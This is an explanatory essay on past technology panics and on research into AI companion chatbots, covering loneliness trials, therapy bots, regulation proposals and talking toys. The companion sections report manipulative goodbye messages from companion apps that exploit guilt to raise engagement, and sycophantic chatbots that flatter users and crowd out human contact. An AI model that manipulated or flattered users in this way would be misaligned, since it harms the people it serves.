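In *panic creation*, adults notice children spending a lot of time on something new. Many assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to change technology. A survey Orben cites found that 53 per cent of policymakers saw technology as an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People then link the new technology to a problem that already troubles them, such as delinquency in the 1950s or teenage depression today.

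Politicians take over in the stage Orben calls *political outsourcing*. Standing up to an industry on behalf of children is popular, and easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. But politicians rarely have a solution, so they ask scientists to find one and often fund the search.

The scientists then start almost from scratch, which Orben calls *wheel reinvention*. They have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they begin by asking whether the new one as a whole harms children in general. Later they ask which children it harms, which content is harmful, and whether children who are already troubled seek out the technology. Researchers complained as early as 1951 that their field went through the same stages with each new technology.

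In the last stage, *no progress; new panic*, the answers arrive too late to guide policy. A newer technology appears and draws away attention and money, and the cycle repeats.

On Orben's account, alarm about a technology usually ends because something newer has arrived, not because research has reassured anyone. This weakens the most common argument from history. People stopped worrying about radio, but that is poor evidence that it did no harm, because they could have turned their attention to something newer, or simply grown used to radio, even if it had been harmful.

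Orben thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants research that could identify it quickly. She recommends that scientists study how a technology's distinctive features affect a specific group of people over a specific period, and report how large the effects are. For a companion chatbot, that might mean studying how the chatbot's professions of affection influence lonely teenagers over six months, instead of studying "chatbot use" among "children".

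David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. He recommended favouring technologies that people can easily correct. That advice applies whether or not the current alarm about AI is justified.

### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) describes hazards that someone had warned about long before governments acted.

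Asbestos is the best-known example of a slow response to an early warning. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. Britain introduced dust controls in some factories in 1931, and in 1999 it banned the last type of asbestos still in use. In the 1920s, after workers making the lead additive for petrol had died, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and others warned that leaded petrol would poison the public. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol about half a century later, in the 1970s, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

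Second-hand smoke took less time to regulate. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer. Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs, in 2004.

Many people died because of these delays, but the dates make the right decision look easier than it was. Historians measure the delay from Deane's warning because she proved correct. Inspectors and doctors in the 1890s must have worried about other materials too, but nobody now records when people first warned about a dust that turned out to be harmless. An official in 1898 would have had to decide which warnings to believe without knowing which would prove correct.

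### Four false alarms in 88

Every case in the first volume of *Late lessons* was about a warning that people had ignored. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* explains that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Yet critics of precaution had published whole books of such examples.

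In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a genuine regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

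Only four cases passed:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government began a mass vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came
- saccharin, the artificial sweetener
- food irradiation, as a danger to consumers' health
- southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize

The alarm over saccharin depended on an analogy between rats and people. The sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats, and regulators feared it would do the same in people. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism responsible does not operate in people.

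Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks, and wrote that "the jury is still out" on another third. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation, dangers that critics had defined too narrowly, and measures that reduced one risk while creating another. They conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking precautions.

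In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox argues that the researchers labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values, and statistical associations as known causes. In a case about dioxin, they counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. Cox points out that such criteria could lead researchers to class even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

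Acid rain shows how much such choices matter. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to forests, crops, lakes or human health in America. A federal assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that acid deposition had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk, which is reasonable because the critics' claim was too broad. But someone who had said only that most American forests were in no known danger would have been right.

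The definition also makes false positives hard to find, because it requires good evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If scientists can rarely establish that something is safe, most false alarms will remain in the "jury is still out" category indefinitely. If regulators had acted in every case in that category and all of them proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to about 33 of the 88.

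The 88 cases were all ones that somebody had already called false alarms, and most came from a small number of books. Finding that only 4 of them were false alarms therefore doesn't show that fewer than 5 per cent of all warnings are false. The study reveals a good deal about the quality of the critics' examples, but very little about how often regulators are wrong. If regulators had acted on 1,000 warnings and 500 were mistaken, the researchers would still have found 4 in 88 if critics had overlooked nearly all of the mistakes and filled their books with bad examples. They could also have found 4 in 88 if only 4 of the 1,000 warnings had been mistaken.

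The count also leaves out alarms that did harm without any regulation. No authority acted on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, so the count excludes it, although the claim frightened some parents out of vaccinating their children. The count would also exclude much of what happened to comic books, because the publishers censored themselves.

The study is still a good reason to check any list of past false alarms before relying on it. Hansen and Tickner add that leaked documents show some companies recruiting scientists, media experts and politicians to defend products that may be hazardous. A company with a dangerous product has an obvious reason to compare its critics to people who were wrong about saccharin.

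### What the lists leave out

Collections of technology panics leave out the technologies that people accepted calmly. Pessimists Archive, for example, documents "technophobia and moral panics", and its organisers believe that looking back at old fears is the best antidote to new ones. A reader of such a collection could easily conclude that people panic about every new technology, and that a panic over chatbots is therefore no evidence of real danger.

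The telephone may be a counterexample to the idea that new technologies cause panic. In a March 2026 *New York Times* essay, which the blogger Currier excerpts, Andrew Heisel describes reviewing more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that used "telephone" or "phone" for the technology during its first 30 years. He found no evidence of panic, and quotes the historian Claude Fischer's judgment that there was "little serious controversy" about the telephone. According to Vox's *150 years ago, nine words changed the world* (2026), Heisel mentions complaints about scammers and prank callers and worries about catching diseases from the mouthpiece, but little of the alarm that greeted the automobile.

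Other writers do count the reaction to the telephone as a panic. Cashmore's *Mediaphobia* includes it in a timeline of major media panics and quotes the historian Michèle Martin's remark that "women were forbidden to use the phone". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the context was that businessmen wanted to keep the line free for commerce. In 1909 a telephone company manager found that 30 per cent of calls were "idle gossip", and disapproved. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America listed the telephone among the inventions that had worried parents.

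These accounts conflict partly because people disagree about how much complaint amounts to a panic. A husband who is annoyed that his wife is on the telephone may not fear for society. Heisel's method is more systematic than relying on anecdotes, though headlines would miss some of what families said about the telephone at home. His result at least suggests that some important inventions cause less alarm than others.

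A fair count would need all four combinations of alarm and harm.

| | Serious harm established later | No serious harm established |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Asbestos, leaded petrol | Radio drama, comic books, saccharin |
| Little early alarm | CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer | The telephone, on Heisel's account |

Collections of panics draw on cases where people raised an alarm and little harm followed, while *Late lessons* draws mainly on cases where harm did follow. Neither includes many cases where nobody raised an alarm, which people need to judge whether alarm is a useful signal.

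Suppose that 40 of 200 new technologies caused alarm, and 10 of those 40 proved seriously harmful (these numbers are invented). Of the other 160, 8 proved harmful. A collection of panics would include only some or all of the 30 false alarms, and a history of ignored warnings only some or all of the 10 true ones. Across all 200 technologies, three-quarters of the alarms were false, but the technologies that caused alarm were five times as likely to be harmful as the others (25 per cent compared with 5). An alarm can therefore be a good reason to investigate even if most alarms are false.

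Nobody has reliable figures on how often alarm about a new technology was followed by serious harm. Collecting them would require a list of technologies drawn up without knowing which had caused alarm, and a rule for deciding what counted as serious harm. Historians would also have to decide how to count alarms that led to precautions. If a warning prompts a manufacturer to remove a danger, the product may later look as though it had always been safe.

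### Nanotechnology between asbestos and modified crops

In the early 2000s, people compared nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, with the asbestos disaster and the controversy over genetically modified crops. Toxicologists worried about carbon nanotubes, minute cylinders of carbon, because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. Officials and companies thought more about genetically modified crops, which many European consumers had rejected a few years earlier.

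These comparisons led to different precautions. People who expected another asbestos wanted to test the materials on animals and protect the workers who handled them, while those who expected another dispute over genetically modified crops wanted to consult the public before people made up their minds.

The comparison of nanotubes with asbestos gave researchers a hypothesis to test. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to those caused by long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. The comparison was therefore informative about fibres of a certain shape, but would have been a poor guide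 to nanotechnology as a whole, which also includes particles in sunscreen.

Nanotechnology did not provoke a public revolt on the scale of the one over genetically modified crops. That does not prove the comparison between the two was wrong, because governments that feared a revolt held public consultations to avoid one, and these may have worked. Alternatively, most people may have had little interest in nanotechnology to begin with.

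"AI chatbot" is a similarly broad term, covering both a program that helps with tax forms and one that says it loves its user. Comparisons with past technologies are likely to be more useful if they focus on a particular feature, as the toxicologists did with fibre length.

### Social media as a precedent

People who argue about chatbots often compare them to social media, the most recent technology to cause widespread alarm about children. But the effects of social media are still disputed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media have contributed to rising depression and anxiety among adolescents. Vox calls the data on teenage mental health alarming (20 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 have had a major depressive episode) but says the science on the cause is more contested than headlines suggest.

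*Is It the Phones?* (Heer, November 2026) quotes a *Boston Review* essay by Lorna Finlayson, who writes that research has so far found little correlation between digital technology and the ills people attribute to it. She does not conclude that the technology is harmless, since its harms and its benefits, such as keeping friends in touch, may roughly cancel out in the averages. Heer adds that some of the worrying trends among teenagers have begun to reverse.

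Randomised trials can separate cause from correlation, but they have answered narrower questions. In one of the best known, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Deactivation improved their well-being slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Adults giving up one platform for a month is very different from children growing up without any social media.

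Lawsuits are unlikely to settle how social media affects teenagers, either. American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies, but a court can decide whether a company failed in a legal duty without establishing the effect on teenagers in general. Some legislators have acted without waiting for an answer. Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

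Social media therefore cannot yet serve as an example of either a false alarm or an ignored warning. Writers on chatbot policy still use it as a precedent, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

In August 2026 Ambrose urged policymakers to avoid "moral panic" about chatbots. Ambrose rejects age checks and bans copied from social media, and advises against relying on warning labels, regulating time limits or repeating the "addiction" narrative. Ambrose would have device makers offer parents a setting that signals to apps and websites when a user is a child, and would support rules on how chatbots handle children's conversations about suicide.

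In November, Belli (2026) argued in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that regulators had failed to act on social media before it did harm at scale, and should not repeat the mistake. Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning in 2017, when companies had begun to let outside researchers use their data. The companies gave this access voluntarily and later restricted it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

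Belli sees chatbot companies in the same position today. They choose their own safety tests, define the harmful behaviour they test for, and publish the results without needing outside confirmation. Belli also expects the privacy risks to be greater. Social media companies must infer from people's behaviour that they are lonely or ill, whereas people tell chatbots such things directly. OpenAI also already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

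Ambrose and Belli disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ambrose mostly discusses rules that keep children away from a product, and Belli rules that open companies to inspection, so a legislator could reject compulsory age checks and still require independent audits. They differ more over the history of social media. Ambrose thinks governments chose the wrong rules, while Belli thinks they made too few.

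Belli's point about access to data is easier to defend, because it does not depend on whether social media made teenagers depressed. It requires only that companies could withdraw researchers' access whenever they liked, and several did. The point is stronger for chatbots, because outside researchers can study public social media posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Researchers therefore have to ask users to donate their records.

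Belli proposes European food law as a better model. It defines what "safe" means, and national authorities take samples to check. This comparison also has a weakness, because inspectors can test food for salmonella, but there is no agreed test for whether months of conversation with an AI have left a lonely person worse off.

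## Chatbot companions: tool, friend, therapist or addictive product

Researchers have measured some effects of chatbots on thousands of volunteers, though there is no agreed test for harm. The results are relevant to the analogies as well as the products, because comparing a chatbot to a tool, friend, therapist or addictive product implies a prediction about how regular use affects people. Some of these predictions are specific enough to test.

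### Four comparisons and what they predict

Most people use chatbots mainly as tools. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 per cent of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. Even on Character.AI, many users see the chatbot as a tool. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words. Of 331 who were still using chatbots about a year later, 44 per cent had at first described a tool, assistant or system, and 40 per cent a supportive companion. Nearly half had described more than one kind of use, so one person can hold several of these comparisons at once.

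The friend analogy better describes what some users feel. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI, which frequently affirms users' views, immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually get from close friends and family.

A chatbot can also seem like a therapist who is available at night and doesn't judge. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 people and found that they expected an AI to be less judgmental and more confidential than a human listener, but less supportive. The expectation of confidentiality may be wrong, since a chatbot company may not have a therapist's professional duty to keep secrets.

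People who see chatbot companions as an addictive product point to how companies try to keep users talking. An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps answered goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and that these messages increased engagement. Xin, Shen and colleagues argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (2026) that dependence on a companion weakens users' ability to decide for themselves, so telling them once about the risks is not enough.

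| Comparison | Baseline | Harms people look for | Harms they may miss | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No software | Wrong answers, leaked data, lost skills | Attachment, grief, less contact with other people | Without it, people spend longer on their work and their social lives stay the same |
| Friend | A human friend | Betrayal, manipulation, loss when the company changes the character | The company's financial interest; a relationship in which only one side has needs | Regular users become less lonely and see no less of other people |
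| Therapist | A trained clinician | Missed crises, bad advice, broken confidences | Harm to users who are not ill; a business reason never to end the treatment | Patients improve as much as they would with a clinician |
| Addictive product | Abstinence | Compulsive use, lost time | Bad advice in a single conversation; benefits that users lose by stopping | Users want it more while liking it less, and are better off without it |

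### Two weeks without AI

The newest trial tests the prediction about tools. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84 per cent used it most often for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

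The results supported neither part of the prediction. The researchers found no significant change in how long people worked, although people may have got less done in the same hours. Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (by 0.10). Their mood and general well-being did not detectably improve.

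The participants' comments suggest an explanation. Of those who abstained for two weeks, 7.7 per cent wrote that they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those facing two weeks without AI may have made an extra effort to see people. All of them had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been less attached to it than other users. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, though the estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for dropout. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later (0.16 standard deviations) among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

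Someone who thinks of chatbots as tools could reply that tools have always changed social life. Drivers with satellite navigation no longer ask strangers the way. This is a fair defence of the word "tool", but anyone who makes it has to accept that a tool can do harm even when it works well. A chatbot that gives excellent recipes, for example, can still replace a call to a parent.

### Does a chatbot friend relieve loneliness?

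People who gain a good friend usually become less lonely without seeing less of other people. Zhang and colleagues ran the longest study of whether this is true of companion chatbots. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Users who were more deeply engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

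These associations were small. Users whose engagement was one standard deviation higher spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. A single later survey measured engagement, time with people and well-being, so the relationship may run the other way, with users who were already seeing less of their friends turning to the chatbot. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

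Trials that randomly assign people to a chatbot can rule out that explanation, but they have been much shorter. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. In a three-week study, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose among styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

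In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, but a trial of this size would probably miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

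In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. By the end, people were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the change of season.

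The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, though they too were small. After allowing for time spent, people given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics. They were also 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5, contrary to the worry that intimate conversations increase dependence. Users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text.

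In a trial of ChatGPT, participants who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more, though accounts of the trial often present these outcomes as effects of heavy use.

Research from 2026 fills two gaps in the trial. Zhao and colleagues added the missing comparison with people who were mostly not using AI. Shi and colleagues examined whom the same 981 participants would choose to talk to about personal matters. Over the 28 days, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people given personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 points among those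 given non-personal topics. The personal conversations therefore made AI a more attractive confidant, although they did not make people more dependent on it. These were stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom the participants turned to afterwards.

Other studies have found that chatbot companions relieve loneliness, mostly over short periods. A chatbot could make a user less lonely for an evening but, over several months, replace some of the people who would have kept them company later.

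### Therapy chatbots

The strongest evidence for chatbots as therapists comes from products that researchers built for therapy. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth gave 210 adults either four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy conversations that experts helped write, or a place on a waiting list. The participants had depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved by about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list, a large effect. Staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger.

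This trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a clinician, because the researchers assigned no participants to one. Comparison with a waiting list can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, since people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere.

Applying this result to ordinary chatbots would be a mistake. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a general-purpose model every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional topics and others about government policy. Those who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with this group, a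 month of talking about policy appeared to improve emotional health, and a month of talking about emotions appeared to make no difference. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable. The participants were also from the general public, with less room for improvement than patients.

A person's expectations affect how well a chatbot seems to listen. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who wanted the AI and got it rated their conversation much higher than people who talked to a human rated theirs. Those who wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no better than a human. Yet the AI's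 replies to both groups were equally empathetic, as scored by a language model. Many earlier studies found AI better than humans at brief emotional support, and this result suggests that much of that advantage depends on people who already think of a chatbot as a good listener.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish between wanting and liking, because people with an addiction can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to look for this pattern. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, joking and ready to claim feelings. They called the warmer versions "relationship-seeking".

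In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and was on average 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These are early signs of dependence but do not amount to a diagnosis.

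The comparison with addictive drugs fits other findings less well. Larger doses of a drug generally deepen dependence, but attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the warmest version put people off. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that in a follow-up to the Replika trial, word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using it. This does not rule out addiction, since smokers also quit, but many users were evidently able to leave.

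In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people were better off without AI in one respect, as the comparison predicts. About four in five of those who completed the two-week version complied fully, but they received $80 for complying and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how hard a devoted Replika user would find it to stop.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that "displacement" may describe the harm better than addiction, because heavy use of a chatbot can crowd out healthier activities even if the user doesn't crave it. The Character.AI survey and the two weeks without AI both fit that explanation. If it is right, television may be a better comparison than cigarettes, because watching television can take up time that would otherwise be spent with friends, whether or not the viewer is addicted.

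### Averages and vulnerable users

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 5 per cent of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average change would be 0.05 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so a trial like theirs would probably miss a change that small.

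Some users appear to be more at risk than others. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. Fang and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they could not assign participants' personalities or past chatbot use.

Companion apps also seem to attract people who are already lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used Replika in which 90 per cent were lonely, compared with 53 per cent in similar student populations. Three per cent said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But there are also cases such as the Garcia lawsuit, in which a mother blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. Neither kind of evidence shows how often companions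 save or endanger lives, because the study had no comparison group and lawsuits follow only the cases that end badly.

The randomised trials don't fill this gap, because they studied adults, mostly from the general population, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. A finding of no average harm under those conditions is weak evidence about the risk to a suicidal teenager using the product alone at night.

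### The proposal to call it a tool again

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that seeing chatbots as social beings itself causes harm. Designers give a chatbot warmth and a personality, and users respond as they would to a person. Users confide in it, but it has nothing at stake and cannot be held to account. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, which reward replies that seem warm and empathetic, so the models learn to agree with users. Users then return for more agreement. In vulnerable people this loop may strengthen delusions or despair. *Tool or Companion?* proposes treating conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human relationships and services rather than replacing them.

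Some of the evidence supports this account. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, those who saw ChatGPT as a friend socialised less. But neither team randomly assigned these perceptions, and Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike.

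It is less clear that changing the description would help. The companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiments changed people's beliefs about the minds of language models, but it did not detectably change how much they relied on one. The chatbot's own behaviour may matter more than a label that calls it a program. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions of an AI moved people's view of it 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", apparently within the first week.

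California and New York already require notices that a chatbot companion is not human (Oduro, 2026, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*). The researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius have cautioned that there is too little evidence to justify making companies remind users of this continually (The State News, 2026).

Calling a chatbot a tool could also distract people from the harm that Zhao and colleagues found among people who already used it as one. The proposal is more convincing as advice to designers. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew to like the colder versions more over four weeks, so a company that made its chatbot less effusive might not lose its users for long. But among participants who chose to say goodbye to their AI when the study ended, about 16 per cent of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent of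 those with other versions.

### Companions as a public health problem

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, compares companion chatbots with drugs and medical devices. It describes three layers of harm: missing safeguards, addictive design, and damage to social skills, especially children's. Under its proposal, companies would have to show before launch that a companion stayed within safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. Regulators could order recalls of companions already on sale, and companies could often comply by updating the software remotely, as carmakers now do. Regulation would depend on a product's effect on health, whether or not its maker intended it for medical use.

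In a brief, Bernstein argues that proposed "bans" on chatbot companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could bring back a redesigned product. Bernstein adds that companies may not fix the problem alone, because one that makes its chatbot less engaging risks losing users to competitors, whereas a common standard would bind them all.

The brief is less persuasive on how large the harm is. It repeats the US Surgeon General's comparison of a lack of social connection with smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That comparison describes people with few social ties, so applying it to chatbots requires evidence of how far chatbots reduce those ties. In the newest trial, the effect on loneliness was a tenth of a standard deviation. The brief also cites research from the OpenAI and MIT project as showing that heavy use increases loneliness, although participants in the trial chose how much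 to use the chatbot.

Critics can object more fundamentally that talk is unlike a toxic substance. Asbestos is dangerous regardless of what the person inhaling it believes, whereas the effect of a conversation depends on what is said, who hears it and what that person would otherwise have done. The same patient, agreeable manner might encourage one user's delusion and persuade another to see a doctor. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that a ban would cut young people off from support that is available at any hour, and that most of them see companions as tools rather than friends. The second point is less reassuring now that a trial has found negative social effects among people who mostly used AI for practical purposes.

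Bernstein has a partial answer to the critics. The proposal targets design features, such as a chatbot's claim to need the user, not opinions. Medicines are also a more forgiving comparison than toxins, because regulators approve many drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. But a regulator who weighs benefits must count all of them, and the brief leaves out therapy and elderly care, where the case for benefits may be strongest. This would be difficult in practice. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* finds no meaningful line, for policy purposes, between companion products and general chatbots that people use for companionship.

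A recall could also harm users, who may feel that they have lost someone, whereas the owners of a recalled car get it back with working brakes. Bernstein acknowledges that users have been greatly distressed when companies altered their companions, and treats this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

### A second possible victim

In all four comparisons, the only possible victims are people. Comparing a chatbot with a person, or even with an animal, raises the possibility that someone could harm the chatbot.

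Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models since 12 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or research. The company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Under the rule suggested earlier for the talking bear, even a small probability of suffering would justify the ban if the possible suffering were great and the ban barely inconvenienced users.

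Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects both parts of that argument. He believes that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in December 2026, because he thinks that models told in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. If he is right about control, the precaution has a serious downside, and even someone who is unsure about AI consciousness might oppose it. But this objection applies to how companies train models, and a company could forbid users to torment a chatbot without telling the chatbot that it has interests.

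Research on companion users suggests that their impressions are poor evidence of whether AIs suffer, though it cannot settle the question. Kirk and colleagues gave participants versions of the same model that differed only in how relationship-seeking they were. After a month, participants who had used a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than those who had used a cold version, by about 5 points out of 100. They were probably responding to the version's manner. For the same reason, a cold manner would not show that an AI had no mind.

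### Which predictions held

The prediction about tools failed most clearly, although the evidence is a small effect in one trial. People who gave up AI did not work measurably longer, and their social lives changed. The prediction about friends has also done poorly. None of the trials described here found that weeks of conversation with a chatbot left people less lonely than a comparison group without one, and some found that people became less satisfied with human company or less inclined to confide in others. The evidence from a full year is similar but cannot separate cause from effect.

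The prediction about addiction was partly correct. Some people came to want a relationship-seeking chatbot more as they liked it less, and people who gave up AI became less lonely. But their mood did not improve, and the most relationship-seeking chatbot was not the most compelling.

The prediction about therapists has not been fully tested, because the Dartmouth trial compared Therabot with a waiting list rather than a clinician. None of these trials had devoted users stop using their companions, and none followed children.

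## Talking toys: toy, playmate or listening device

Companies also put companion chatbots in soft toys and small robots sold for children as young as three. A talking bear is a toy, but a child may treat it as a playmate, and it contains a microphone connected to the internet. Each description calls for a different safety check, and a bear can pass one but fail another.

### Three checks for one bear

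Toy standards mostly concern physical injury. According to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy survey by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 tests and standards (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Independent laboratories must test anything designed mainly for children of 12 or younger. Lead may make up no more than 100 parts per million of a toy, and certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, no more than 0.1 per cent. Testers check for choking hazards by seeing whether any loose part fits inside a cylinder about three centimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. They check flammability by setting light to the toy and timing how fast the flame spreads.

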